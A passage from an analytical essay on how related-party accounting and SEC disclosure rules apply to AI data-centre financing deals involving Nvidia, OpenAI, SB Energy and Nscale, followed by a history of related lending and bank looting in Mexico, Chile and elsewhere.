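US companies follow the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), the rulebook of the Financial Accounting Standards Board. SoftBank and most large companies outside the US follow international standards, which cover related parties in IAS 24. Companies that sell shares to the American public must also follow the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including Item 404 of its Regulation S-K.

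| Rule | Question | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ASC 850 | Is this party related to the company? | Control, significant influence, or over 10% of the votes |
| ASC 323 | Does an investor have significant influence? | Presumed at 20% or more of the voting shares |
| ASC 810 | Must one firm add another's assets and debts to its own? | Power plus significant losses or benefits; no percentage |
| IAS 24 | Is this party related to the company? | Control, significant influence (presumed at 20%) or a role in key management |
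| Item 404 | Must the company disclose a deal with an insider? | Over $120,000; insiders include owners of over 5% of a voting class |

**Control** is the power to direct a firm's management and policies, which under ASC 850 can come "through ownership, by contract, or otherwise". A company can therefore control another without owning any of its shares. ASC 810 addresses this possibility for variable interest entities (VIEs), which either have too little equity to finance themselves or have shareholders who lack the normal powers and risks of owners. Many special-purpose vehicles are VIEs. A company must consolidate a VIE, meaning add its assets and debts to its own, if the company both has power over the activities that "most significantly impact the VIE's economic performance" and must bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the VIE.

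**Significant influence** is a say in a firm's operating and financial policies that falls short of control. Under ASC 323, an investor with 20% or more of the voting shares is presumed to have it. An investor with less is presumed not to, "unless such ability can be demonstrated". The evidence can include a board seat, a role in making policy, large transactions between the two firms, exchanges of managers or dependence on the investor's technology. Whether another shareholder owns a bigger block also matters. US rules don't count unexercised warrants towards the 20%, while international rules take account of warrants that the holder could exercise now.

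An investor with significant influence over another firm normally uses the equity method and reports its share of that firm's profits and losses in its own earnings. Under ASC 850, the firm is then a related party of the investor.

Under ASC 850, two subsidiaries of the same parent are related because they are under common control. Two firms can also be related without common control if a third party owns part of one and can significantly influence the other, to the extent that one of the two firms "might be prevented from fully pursuing its own separate interests".

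Management and family links can also make parties related. ASC 850 covers a company's managers, owners of more than 10% of its votes, and their immediate families. Item 404 covers directors, executive officers, owners of more than 5% of a voting class, and specified relatives, including in-laws. It requires the company to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which one of these people has a "direct or indirect material interest".

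Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered* reports that one of the executives leading Nvidia's financing deals was a vice president who is the son-in-law of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Item 404 covers sons-in-law, so Nvidia has to disclose his pay if it exceeds $120,000. The deals he worked on would need disclosure under Item 404 only if he or another insider had a material interest in them beyond working for Nvidia, and the article reports none.

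Two exceptions in IAS 24 matter a great deal for compute. Lenders and other providers of finance are not related parties "simply by virtue of their normal dealings with an entity", even if they affect its freedom of action. Likewise, a major supplier or customer is not a related party merely because one firm depends on the other. But the standard directs companies to look at the substance of a relationship, so these exceptions don't cover a supplier that also has real power over its customer's policies.

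### Nvidia and OpenAI

State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at roughly $852 billion. At that valuation, Nvidia's $30 billion of shares would be about 3.5% of the company, not counting any shares it already held. To own 20%, Nvidia would need about $170 billion of shares.

Nvidia's accounts show that it can't have come close to this. In July 2026, Nvidia reported $47.9 billion of shares in private companies, in total. OpenAI was private, so even if every one of those dollars had been in OpenAI, the stake would have been about 5.6%. The true figure should be well below that, because Nvidia has many other private investments. (The estimate assumes that Nvidia valued its OpenAI shares at about the $852 billion price.)

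Nvidia's stake is therefore also below the 10% threshold at which ASC 850 treats an owner as a related party. The stake could still count under Item 404 if OpenAI sold shares to the public, because the 5% test applies to each class of voting shares. A holder of 3.5% of the whole company might own more than 5% of one class.

It is harder to decide whether Nvidia has significant influence over OpenAI despite its small stake. Nvidia hopes to sell OpenAI roughly $600 billion of equipment by 2030, which is certainly a material transaction. OpenAI depends on Nvidia's technology. In Ohio, it can use almost no other company's technology, and Nvidia can block changes to the leases.

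Nvidia probably isn't a related party of OpenAI under ASC 850. OpenAI buys chips from AMD for other sites, Nvidia hasn't announced a seat on OpenAI's board, and much larger shareholders reduce Nvidia's influence. Microsoft is a related party because it has used the equity method for its stake, which was roughly 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Yet Nvidia may well have more bargaining power than Microsoft over OpenAI's access to chips.

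The guarantee and exclusivity alone don't change this conclusion. Firms often accept restrictions at one site for better financing, and OpenAI can still decide what to build, whom to hire and which chips to use elsewhere. The conclusion is uncertain mainly because Nvidia hasn't published its rights as a shareholder or the letter agreement behind the guarantee. A veto over OpenAI's budget or its purchases from other chipmakers would be strong evidence of influence.

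The clearest related parties in Nvidia's accounts are infrastructure financiers that it doesn't name. Nvidia uses the equity method for its stakes in them, so they meet ASC 850's definition of a related party. The stakes may be small, because the SEC's staff expects investors to use the equity method for limited partnership interests above about 3% to 5%. If one of these financiers lends to a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips, the loan isn't a transaction with Nvidia, so Nvidia may not have to disclose it.

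The AI cloud company Nscale is a simpler case. Aker, a Norwegian investment company, owns around 23% of it, according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). That holding exceeds the 5%, 10% and 20% thresholds. Aker had $3.31 billion at stake when its chief executive called a cancelled Microsoft contract "minor" shortly before Nscale's planned share sale. He may have been right, but investors would want to know about Aker's holding before relying on his opinion.

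### SB Energy, SoftBank and the landlord companies

SoftBank controls SB Energy, so those two are related under every test. It is less clear whether OpenAI and SB Energy are related. OpenAI will own a single-digit percentage of SB Energy after its initial public offering (IPO), according to The Wall Street Journal's *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*, and a stake of that size could fall on either side of Item 404's 5% threshold.

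OpenAI also has warrants on SB Energy shares. W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that pricing the IPO would unlock some of them. Warrants that a holder can exercise within 60 days count towards the SEC's 5% test, so the IPO could put OpenAI over the 5% threshold.

SoftBank controls SB Energy, the landlord, and owns a large part of OpenAI, the tenant. If SoftBank can also significantly influence OpenAI, the two companies could also be related through SoftBank, whatever OpenAI's stake in SB Energy. OpenAI influences SB Energy in practical ways too. When OpenAI announced its investment in SB Energy, it described a preferred but non-exclusive partnership that would use OpenAI's data-centre designs.

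Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early personal investor in SB Energy. If OpenAI were subject to Item 404, it would have to consider whether this gave him a material interest in the leases. The rule exempts an interest that comes only from owning shares in the other company if all the insiders together own less than 10%. A board should still ask about a smaller stake, since 2% of a company worth $50 billion is $1 billion.

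Nvidia's stake in SB Energy is also close to the 5% threshold. *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing* (Basil, 2026) reports that Nvidia committed to buy $1.5 billion of shares at the IPO price. Renaissance Capital quotes the prospectus as describing both a private placement and a prepaid contract for shares. These appear to be separate purchases of $1.5 billion each, which would explain earlier reports of a $3 billion investment. At the $50 billion target valuation given by W.Media, Nvidia would own about 3% of SB Energy with one purchase and 6% with both. Nvidia will receive Class N shares, and the 5% test counts only voting shares.

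ASC 810 governs whether Nvidia must consolidate the companies that will own the individual Ohio buildings. Each is probably a variable interest entity (VIE) if lenders supply nearly all of its money. Nvidia's guarantee could expose it to significant losses, so consolidation would then depend on whether Nvidia has power over the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance. SB Energy builds and operates the campus, and Nvidia's consent rights mostly protect it as guarantor. ASC 810 doesn't count purely protective rights as power.

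After a default, however, Nvidia's decisions about the lease and the building might affect the landlord company's results more than anything SB Energy did. A company has to keep reassessing its power over a VIE, so Nvidia might have to bring the landlord's debts onto its own balance sheet just when OpenAI had failed. Nvidia reported in August that it was "not the primary beneficiary" of its VIE investments, so it didn't have to consolidate them, but that statement covers its stakes in financiers as of July, before it signed the Ohio guarantees.

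### What unrelated firms must disclose

ASC 460 requires a guarantor to disclose a guarantee even if it has no other tie to the borrower and is unlikely to have to pay. It must describe the guarantee, how long it lasts, what would trigger a payment, the most it could have to pay before any recoveries, and whether it could recover the money from someone else. Nvidia reported a maximum of $108.5 billion for all its guarantees, almost all of it for Ohio.

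Public companies use Form 8-K to report important events. Item 2.03 of the form covers new guarantees and requires a company to report a material obligation under an off-balance-sheet arrangement within four business days of entering into it. Nvidia filed under this item on the day it announced the Ohio deal. If a later default by OpenAI increased what Nvidia owed, Item 2.04 could require a new report.

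Companies also have to disclose when a customer accounts for 10% or more of revenue, but ASC 280 lets them withhold the customer's name. Nvidia reported that one direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue, or about $15.4 billion, in the quarter ending in July. Five direct customers together owed 70% of its accounts receivable. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies, so naming them wouldn't necessarily reveal which developer used the chips.

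Item 303 of Regulation S-K also covers off-balance-sheet arrangements. It requires management's discussion of the accounts to include commitments to entities outside those accounts that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company. Nvidia, for example, disclosed $25 billion of future equity investments in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, and $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expects to pass on to third parties. It gave the year in which each kind of payment falls due but did not name the recipients.

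### What the Ohio filings revealed

The public learned the terms of the Ohio deal over three months. Nvidia's filing of 17 August gave the cap, the triggers and OpenAI's promise to repay. State of AI pointed out that day that the filing left out the schedule of minimum values and didn't explain what Nvidia received in return. Nine days later, Nvidia filed the redacted form of the guarantee and confirmed that it had obtained exclusivity in exchange.

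Some of the redactions hide very little. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* notes that Nvidia removed the tenant's name from the guarantee, but Nvidia names OpenAI's affiliate elsewhere in the same quarterly report. The missing schedule matters much more because it determines what Nvidia would owe in an ordinary default. SEC rules let a company redact terms from an exhibit if the terms are immaterial and the company treats them as confidential. The company doesn't need prior approval, but SEC staff can ask to see the full text.

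The Wall Street Journal found in SB Energy's IPO documents that OpenAI had signed 17 leases for about 8 gigawatts, nearly twice the capacity that Nvidia has guaranteed. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI may have to find a different guarantor in some circumstances. According to the documents, the value of OpenAI's warrants rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion at the end of June.

SB Energy gave OpenAI the warrants to attract it as a tenant at a site in Texas, and will deduct their cost from the lease revenue over time. The warrants are in effect a discount on the rent, so anyone who compared only the cash rent with rents at other data centres would overestimate what OpenAI pays.

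On 19 November, SB Energy filed the signed guarantee for the first building. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), an analysis in an independent newsletter, points to a clause that lets the landlord sell the building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. Nvidia's August form already contained this clause. A bank lending to the buyer might assume the guarantee came with the building, but any payment would go to the previous owner. The clause requires the buyer to sign a waiver, so the buyer should know about the arrangement, but its lenders would need to ask.

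News coverage is a poor substitute for the filings on points like these. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports a statement by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. Each guarantee generally starts only with its lease, but a lender could take Kress's statement to mean that Nvidia covers the construction period.

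### What the prospectuses add

A prospectus usually discloses more about related parties than a quarterly report does. Under Item 404, it must cover three years of transactions with insiders and describe how the company approves them. Until a developer publishes a prospectus, outsiders learn about its ties mostly from the filings of its suppliers and landlords.

SB Energy's prospectus shows that its only data-centre customers, SoftBank and OpenAI, both own shares in it. Basil reports a backlog of about $439 billion, but none of SB Energy's data centres was operating when it filed. SB Energy warned that it was "substantially dependent" on OpenAI. It has also agreed to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services, which is trivial compared with the leases but creates another tie.

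The main concern in the prospectus Nscale (2026) filed in September is one customer and the money needed to serve it. Nscale had ordered Nvidia chips for its $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic without binding commitments for any of the financing the contract required, Sen reports in *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract*. The company already had $5.5 billion of debt, according to Dina (2026) in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. The contract makes up over 40% of Nscale's $103 billion backlog, and Anthropic can leave if the financing isn't ready by a deadline, as The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal* reports.

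CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus is more useful on customers than Nvidia's quarterly report because it names Microsoft as the source of 62% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue. Item 404 would cover CoreWeave's capacity agreement with Nvidia in any period when Nvidia owned more than 5% of a class of CoreWeave's voting securities. If Nvidia's holding fell to 4.9%, its interest in the agreement would barely change, but Item 404 would no longer require CoreWeave to disclose the agreement as an insider transaction.

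The three companies' backlogs need different checks. SB Energy's comes from its owners, so a reviewer should examine the discounts. Nscale's depends on money it hasn't raised, and CoreWeave's early revenue depended heavily on one customer that didn't need anyone's guarantee.

### Promises without a contract

Many firms seem to have relied on support that Nvidia had no legal duty to provide. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November. While he was away, cloud companies worried that Nvidia would withdraw, according to Hindustan Times. Open Magazine's *Nvidia's AI Financing Deals May Face Tighter US Scrutiny Over Financial Stability* (2026) cites a Taiwanese chip executive who expected Huang to honour his earlier commitments to fund cloud and AI companies. If those commitments had all been enforceable, who ran Nvidia should have mattered much less. This is indirect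 evidence, from an executive outside the deals, and it doesn't show that Huang made any particular promise.

The evidence on Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan is stronger. The memorandum was a few pages long and did not commit the investment firms to raise any money, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal for *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. Nvidia agreed only to consider guarantees case by case. The parties did not expect to complete anything before 2027.

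Disclosure rules treat such promises in several ways.

- A company doesn't have to report an obligation under Item 2.03 until it has signed or otherwise entered into an agreement that others can enforce against it. In most US states, a promise to pay someone else's debt must be in writing to be enforceable.
- Item 404 covers "currently proposed" transactions with insiders. If Nvidia owned more than 5% of Nscale's voting shares, Nscale might have to disclose their guarantee talks before they signed anything. With a smaller stake, it wouldn't have to do so under this item.
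- ASC 810 requires a company to disclose support that it gave a VIE without being obliged to. It also requires companies to consider implied guarantees when they decide who bears a VIE's losses.
- Under ASC 606, the standard on revenue, contracts can be "written, oral, or implied by an entity's customary business practices". If a chipmaker privately promised to rent back a customer's unused chips, it would have to consider whether that promise changed how much revenue it could report from the sale.

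Securities fraud law also applies to voluntary announcements. A company that advertises $500 billion of financing without explaining that nobody has committed any money risks misleading investors. The joint release mentioned that final agreements were still needed, but readers who saw only the headline figure could easily have missed this.

The main gap in disclosure occurs when a customer starts spending because it expects a guarantee that its supplier hasn't yet signed. The customer may have to warn investors that it lacks financing, as Nscale did, but the supplier can often stay silent about the negotiation even while it books orders for chips.

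### A minimum disclosure table

A table of this kind could accompany any compute deal above, say, $1 billion. It would apply whether or not the parties count as related, so that a 4.9% stake wouldn't be missed. Some details would go only to lenders and the supervisor with power over the deal.

| Item | Publish | Share in confidence | Ohio, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Each party and its controlling owner | Owners and lenders of each vehicle | Main companies named |
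| Other ties | Shares, warrants, supply contracts, directors and family links, with sizes and dates | Shareholder agreements | Spread across several filings |
| Related-party status | Conclusion under each rule | Reasoning and evidence | Nvidia describes OpenAI's affiliate as a customer |
| Guarantee | Maximum, triggers, start and end | Minimum values and formulas | Cap and triggers public; schedule redacted |
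| Benefits to the guarantor | Exclusivity, warrants and fees | Detailed exceptions and prices | Exclusivity public; exceptions not spelled out |
| Right to payment | Who gets the money and whether a seller can keep the right | Transfers and pledges to lenders | Public |
| Control rights | Vetoes, powers after default and any say over the use of compute | Full wording | Partly public |
| Unsigned support | Whether the project needs it | Drafts and letters | Nvidia's option on further capacity is public |

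The companies should update the table when they change a term, sell a large stake or sign a deal that was previously only planned. A table published with the announcement and never updated would have missed most of what SB Energy's prospectus revealed.

Confidentiality is a serious objection to publishing more than this. Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed that a building is worth at least $11.7 billion, and OpenAI leaves. A prospective tenant who knows that figure also knows that Nvidia will cover any shortfall, which leaves the landlord little reason to hold out for a higher rent. If the tenant therefore offers $8 billion instead of $9 billion, Nvidia loses another $1 billion. That is a good reason to keep the schedule private, but not the list of shareholdings or the existence of a veto.

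Disclosure should cost little compared with the value of the deals. Careful lenders already collect most of this information, and the lawyers have written the contracts that contain it. Tracing the investors in private funds would cost more, so the table includes only controlling owners and large or otherwise relevant stakes. A bigger worry is that companies would bury the important ties in a long list of minor ones.

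Evidence on whether disclosure changes conduct is mixed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A financier might likewise feel freer to press for a bad deal once it has declared its interest.

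Hans Christensen and colleagues found better results in a 2017 study of US mines. A new law required public companies to include their mines' safety records, which were already publicly available, in their financial reports. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines that the law didn't cover, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. This suggests that presenting scattered facts to investors can affect managers. But injuries are much easier to count and compare than conflicts of interest, so the effect on compute deals could well be weaker.

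There is also some evidence from Ohio itself, where Nvidia cut its initial commitment after its shares fell on the report of a $250 billion guarantee. The Wall Street Journal attributes the cut to the market's reaction, but Kress had also become sceptical of the deal's size, so Nvidia might have reduced its commitment anyway. Shareholders could react to the report by selling at once, but someone whose pension fund or insurer had lent to the project would not have had that option, even with the same information.

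## What happened when banks lent to their owners' firms

In many countries, industrial families have owned banks that lent to the families' other companies. Economists call this related lending. It is much better documented than AI finance, where few loans are old enough to have gone bad. In some cases the lending ruined the bank, and in others it seems to have done little harm.

### The owner's arithmetic

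Suppose a businesswoman owns 20% of a bank and 80% of a steelmaker, and decides whom the bank lends to. If the bank lends the steelmaker a dollar and the steelmaker never repays it, she gains 80 cents through the steelmaker and loses 20 cents through the bank, a net gain of 60 cents. In general, someone who owns a share *a* of the bank and a share *b* of the borrower gains *b* − *a* on every dollar the bank gives the borrower and gets nothing back for.

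She can profit at the bank's expense even if the loan doesn't default. If the bank charges the steelmaker 4 percentage points less than the market rate on $100 million, it gives away $4 million a year. She gains $3.2 million of that through the steelmaker and loses $800,000 through the bank. She doesn't need a stake in the lender either. Harbour, which lent pension savers' money in the earlier example, owned none of the savings (*a* = 0) and a fifth of the borrower (*b* = 20%).

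In these sums, the bank's shareholders absorb the whole loss. But banks lend mostly depositors' money, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. The table shows who pays if the steelmaker borrows $100 million and repays nothing.

| Bank's capital | Her loss on the bank | Other shareholders' loss | Loss to depositors or the state | Her net gain |
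|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $20 million | $80 million | None | $60 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | $95 million | $79 million |

As the bank's capital shrinks, her gain grows only modestly, but the amount she can waste and still profit grows much more. Diverting money usually costs something, because she may have to pay accomplices or have the steelmaker buy things it doesn't need. At the bank with $200 million of capital, she profits only if more than $25 million of the $100 million ends up as real value in the steelmaker. At the bank with $5 million, anything above $1.25 million is enough, so she would still make money if $98 million were wasted.

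An owner who controls both a bank and a steelmaker that borrows from it can decide whether the steelmaker repays. *Related Lending* (La Porta, López-de-Silanes and Zamarripa, 2002) models this choice by assuming that an owner who defaults loses her bank shares but keeps her other companies. Suppose her share of the steelmaker's debt is $40 million. In a good year her bank shares are worth $50 million, so she has the steelmaker repay to keep them. In a recession other borrowers default, her bank shares fall to $5 million, and she lets the steelmaker default too, even if it could pay. The bank then loses its loans to her companies when it most needs the money.

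### When bankruptcy pays

Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, describe the same temptation for any company whose debts someone else will cover. If running the company well is worth more to its owners than the most they can take out of it now, they do best by running it well. If they can take out more than that, they do best by taking it and leaving the creditors with a company that can't pay. For example, if a solvent bank is worth $20 million to its owners but inflated accounts let them take out $30 million, they gain by bankrupting it.

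Creditors who expected looting would refuse to lend, so Akerlof and Romer think it is most common where a government guarantees the debts, as it does with insured deposits. Owners willing to break the law can take out more, but must subtract the expected cost of being sued or prosecuted from their gains.

Before this paper, economists mostly explained such bank failures as gambling. The owner of a nearly bankrupt bank makes risky loans because she keeps the winnings and the deposit insurer covers the losses. But a gambler still wants the loans repaid, while a looter has no reason to care. Akerlof and Romer used this difference to interpret the 1980s failures of American savings and loans, which took deposits and made mortgages. Many of them didn't check what borrowers told them, and some didn't even require an application. This makes little sense for a gambler, but incompetence could also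 explain it, so missing paperwork is a reason to look for payments to the owners and doesn't prove that there were any.

Deals with affiliates can move value out of a lender even if it pays no dividend. In 1988, Southmark Corporation gave its subsidiary San Jacinto Savings and Loan a group of companies in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the exchange based on that valuation. By 1990 it was clear that the companies had negative value.

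Some savings and loans also created their own profits by lending property developers enough to cover the land, the building, a developer's fee and a reserve for several years of interest on the loan. The lender then recorded the interest payments as income, although they came from money it had lent. The loan couldn't default until the reserve ran out, even if nobody wanted the building.

Akerlof and Romer drew many of their examples from legal proceedings, so the cases are probably more flagrant than most. Testing whether related loans are worse in general requires a sample that wasn't selected for scandal.

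### Mexico's privatised banks

Mexico nationalised its commercial banks in 1982 and sold control of them to private owners in 1991 and 1992. The buyers were mostly families that already controlled industrial groups. To keep banking and industry apart, the law barred industrial companies from controlling a bank and limited an individual to owning 5% of one, or 10% with the finance ministry's permission.

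These limits had little effect at Banco Serfin, the third-largest bank. Its chairman, Adrián Sada González, owned 8% of the capital but had far more influence than that stake suggested. Other directors and officers owned another 33.6%, two of his sons sat on the board, and eleven of the board's forty-four members were related to one another by blood or marriage. He was also chairman and largest shareholder of Vitro, a glassmaker. Related parties received 12 of the bank's 20 largest private-sector loans.

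The rules on insider loans were also weak. A large loan to an insider needed approval from a majority of the board, but directors with a stake in the loan could vote. A state fund, FOBAPROA, guaranteed all deposits, however risky the bank was.

In December 1994 the Mexican peso collapsed, and a deep recession followed. La Porta and colleagues used this crisis to study which borrowers repaid their loans. Their study covered 17 banks that together held 93% of the banking system's assets. Each bank had to give the supervisor a list of its 300 largest loans. The researchers randomly sampled about 90 borrowers per bank from these lists and followed more than 1,500 loans until December 1999.

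A borrower counted as related if it was a shareholder, director or officer of the bank, a family member of one, a firm where any of these people was a director or officer, or a firm in which the bank owned shares. The underlying legal definition covered shareholders with at least 1% of the bank's votes, well below the 5% to 20% thresholds in the American rules on disclosure and accounting.

The researchers sampled 45 related and 45 unrelated loans from each bank where they could. They compared the two groups using regressions, rather than pairing each related loan with a similar unrelated one. The regressions adjusted for the borrower's size and debts, the loan's currency, whether its interest rate was fixed, the industry, the year and the bank. Some versions covered only companies and also adjusted for profitability.

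| Before adjustment | Unrelated borrowers | Related borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Average real interest rate on floating-rate peso loans | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Loans backed by collateral | 84% | 53% |
| Average grace period | 4.8 months | 12.2 months |
| Loans that defaulted | 37.0% | 66.4% |
| Average recovery per dollar of bad loans | 46 cents | 27 cents |
| Average recovery per dollar of all loans | 79 cents | 49 cents |

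Related loans made up about 20% of commercial lending, based on the largest loans. After adjustment, related borrowers paid interest rates about 4 percentage points lower than unrelated borrowers did.

A bank may charge a related borrower a low interest rate because it knows the borrower is safe, so a low rate doesn't prove favouritism. La Porta and colleagues call this explanation the information view. Its simplest version predicts that related borrowers will default less often than unrelated ones, but in Mexico they defaulted far more often. Banks also recovered less from related borrowers after a default, even among loans with no collateral.

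### How much more often related borrowers defaulted

Summaries of the study give figures that seem contradictory. In the abstract, La Porta and colleagues wrote that related loans were "33% more likely to default". Since 37% of unrelated loans defaulted, that would mean, taken literally, that about 49% of related loans did, but their table gives 66.4%.

With everything else held equal, a related loan was 33 to 35 percentage points more likely to go bad. That regression also counts as bad a few loans on which the bank took a loss without a formal default. The unadjusted default rate was about 80% higher for related loans than for unrelated ones.

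*Looting Mexican Banks* (2002), the National Bureau of Economic Research's short summary of the study, gives different default rates, 77.4% for related borrowers and 32.1% for unrelated borrowers. In the paper itself, the 77.4% covers only related individuals and privately held related companies, and excludes related companies listed on the stock exchange, which defaulted much less. The paper's introduction gives 32.1% as the equivalent rate for unrelated parties, but the figure doesn't appear in any of the tables. The safest figures to quote are 66.4% and 37.0%, or the adjusted gap of 33 to 35 percentage points.

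### Was it looting?

Innocent explanations for the high defaults are possible, but several other findings make them less convincing. The crisis may have hit the owners' industries hardest, or their companies may have suffered when their banks got into trouble.

Banks that later failed increased their related lending as they weakened. On average, related parties held 14% of these banks' large loans in December 1993, 15% a year before the owners lost control, and 27% when they lost it. At the banks that survived, the share rose only from 10% to 13%. This pattern is consistent with owners diverting money, because diversion costs an owner less as her bank shares lose value. La Porta and colleagues also found that borrowers who got their first loan after the devaluation defaulted about as often as earlier ones. This is evidence against the information view, which could explain the increase only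 if the owners' companies had unusually good projects just as their banks were failing. New loans to such projects should have done better than earlier loans.

The banks also seem to have given their owners' private companies lower interest rates than those companies' repayment record justified. The researchers couldn't see how much of each borrower the bank's owners held, so they used a stock-exchange listing as a rough sign of a smaller stake. Among unrelated borrowers, listed companies paid interest rates about 3 percentage points lower than unlisted ones. Among related borrowers, the gap almost disappeared, although the listed companies were far less likely to default.

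The owners often profited from the arrangement. At the median bank, related parties had received 72 cents in large loans for every dollar the buyer had paid for control of the bank. The average was $1.50. Many owners lost their banks but kept their industrial companies. Fourteen of the related borrowers that defaulted were listed on the stock exchange, but only one listed industrial company went bankrupt.

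The study probably missed some related lending. Auditors found that some bankers had lent to each other's associates, so that neither bank's books showed a loan to its own insiders, and others may have used front men. But the researchers sampled loans from a year into the crisis, when some owners had already started to divert money, so the results may show related lending at its worst.

The journal version of *Related Lending* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Zamarripa, 2003) does not generalise from its single country and crisis, and I would not either.

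 They concluded that it is a form of looting "in some important settings".

### Chile's conglomerates

Chile's military government, which took power in 1973, sold banks and companies that its socialist predecessor had nationalized. It also freed interest rates and let new banks open. Conglomerates known as *grupos* bought many of the banks. The two largest *grupos*, Cruzat-Larraín and one led by Javier Vial, jointly controlled Banco de Chile with stakes of 31% and 10%. Cruzat-Larraín also controlled Banco de Santiago outright. A group that owned 10% of a bank and 80% of a factory would gain 70 cents on each dollar it diverted from the bank to the factory.

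In early 1977 the government rescued a failing bank, Banco Osorno, and saved its foreign creditors from losses. Brock (2000) argues in *Financial Safety Nets* that this amounted to an implicit guarantee for the other banks. Lenders asked for less compensation for risk, and credit to the private sector rose from 8.8% of GDP in 1977 to 39.3% in 1981.

The groups could also make money from the exchange rate. In June 1979 the government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar, but Chilean prices and wages kept rising, so a devaluation became increasingly likely. Akerlof and Romer put interest rates in this period at around 50% on peso loans, about 20% on dollar loans within Chile, and roughly 15% on dollars borrowed abroad.

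Suppose a group's bank borrowed $100 million abroad at 15% annual interest and lent it at 20% to a company in the same group, which converted it into pesos and lent those out at 50%. The group would make $35 million a year until the peso fell. If the peso then lost half its value, the company's peso loans would be worth $50 million, and it would default on its debt to the bank. By then, the group could have paid out several years of profits.

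Regulators had required banks to match their dollar debts with dollar assets, and this bank would have complied, because the company owed it dollars. But the rule had only moved the currency risk into a loan to a related company. The authorities' supervision missed this risk, though Country Studies' *Banking Reform and the Financial Sector* goes too far in stating that they exercised no supervision at all while the banks grew.

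The groups could also inflate their banks' capital. Brock describes a practice called double-gearing, in which a bank lends $100 to a company in its own group and the company uses the money to buy $100 of new shares in the bank. The bank reports $100 more capital, even though nobody has put in new money. If the company fails, the bank's loss on the loan wipes out the added capital.

The government devalued the peso in June 1982. By December, concentrated credit made up 25% of loans at the banks that the state would later rescue, compared with 11% at other banks. At the banks it would rescue, this credit was about three times capital and reserves, so losing a third of it would have wiped out their capital. Across the banking system, related portfolios accounted for nearly 20% of the total.

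On 13 January 1983 the government took over the flagship banks of the two largest conglomerates, giving it control of more than half of the financial system's assets. Both groups went bankrupt and were liquidated, according to the encyclopedia entry *Grupo Cruzat-Larraín*. The state guaranteed all existing bank debt. A cheaper exchange rate for borrowers with dollar debts had cost about $3.4 billion by the end of 1987, and the central bank eventually wrote off around $2 billion to recapitalise the banks. These sums also cover losses that did not come from related lending.

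Akerlof and Romer count Chile as a case of looting, noting that the conservatively run state bank, Banco del Estado, and the local affiliates of foreign banks remained solvent through the same devaluation. But the evidence is weaker than for Mexico. Real wages had risen by about 20% in two years and many companies had little capital left, so they might have defaulted on loans from any lender. The two groups also lost their industrial companies, which a successful looter would want to keep. They may have borrowed recklessly because they believed the government's promise that the exchange rate would hold. The guarantee would have encouraged that mistake as well as looting.

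### Russia, New England and early Mexico

Industrial owners controlled banks in many other countries. La Porta and colleagues list Russia among them, citing Luc Laeven's *Insider Lending and Bank Ownership* (2001). The ownership pattern shows that Russian owners had a similar opportunity to divert money, but finding out how often they took it would require a comparison of repayments like the one in Mexico.

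Naomi Lamoreaux's *Insider Lending* (1994), a history of banking in industrial New England, describes such lending much more favourably. In the early nineteenth century, bank directors routinely lent to themselves, their relatives and their businesses. Outsiders knew this and bought bank shares partly to invest in those businesses. The banks relied heavily on shareholders' money and much less on deposits than modern banks do. Reliable information about strangers was scarce, and Lamoreaux argues that lending to insiders "may actually have been less risky than extending credit to outsiders".

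The shareholders of a bank like this have good reason to watch the directors. If it has $60 of capital for every $100 of loans and the directors divert $50, the shareholders bear the entire loss. At a bank with $5 of capital, they would bear a tenth of it.

Lending to insiders was widespread among Mexican banks from 1888 to 1913. In *Related lending and economic performance*, Maurer and Haber (2007) found little evidence that this credit went to the wrong firms, even though the period included a financial crisis and a government-organised rescue. They argue that bankers lent to people they knew because investigating strangers and enforcing contracts against them was expensive. In their view, whether related lending leads to looting depends on whether other institutions give people a reason to monitor the directors.

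Related lending had very different results in Mexico eighty years apart, which is strong evidence that it does not always fail. The contrast doesn't quite prove that early Mexican bankers treated everyone fairly, because a bank can lend to productive firms and still charge its owners too little interest, at the expense of its other shareholders.

*Interlocking directorates, access to credit, and business performance in Chile* (Braun, Briones and Islas, 2019) also considers the more favourable explanation. It examines whether Chilean companies in the early twentieth century put directors on the boards of banks, or shared directors with them, to get around a shortage of outside finance. A company with a good project and no access to credit would have had a reason to do this without planning to loot the bank.

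### What separated good outcomes from bad

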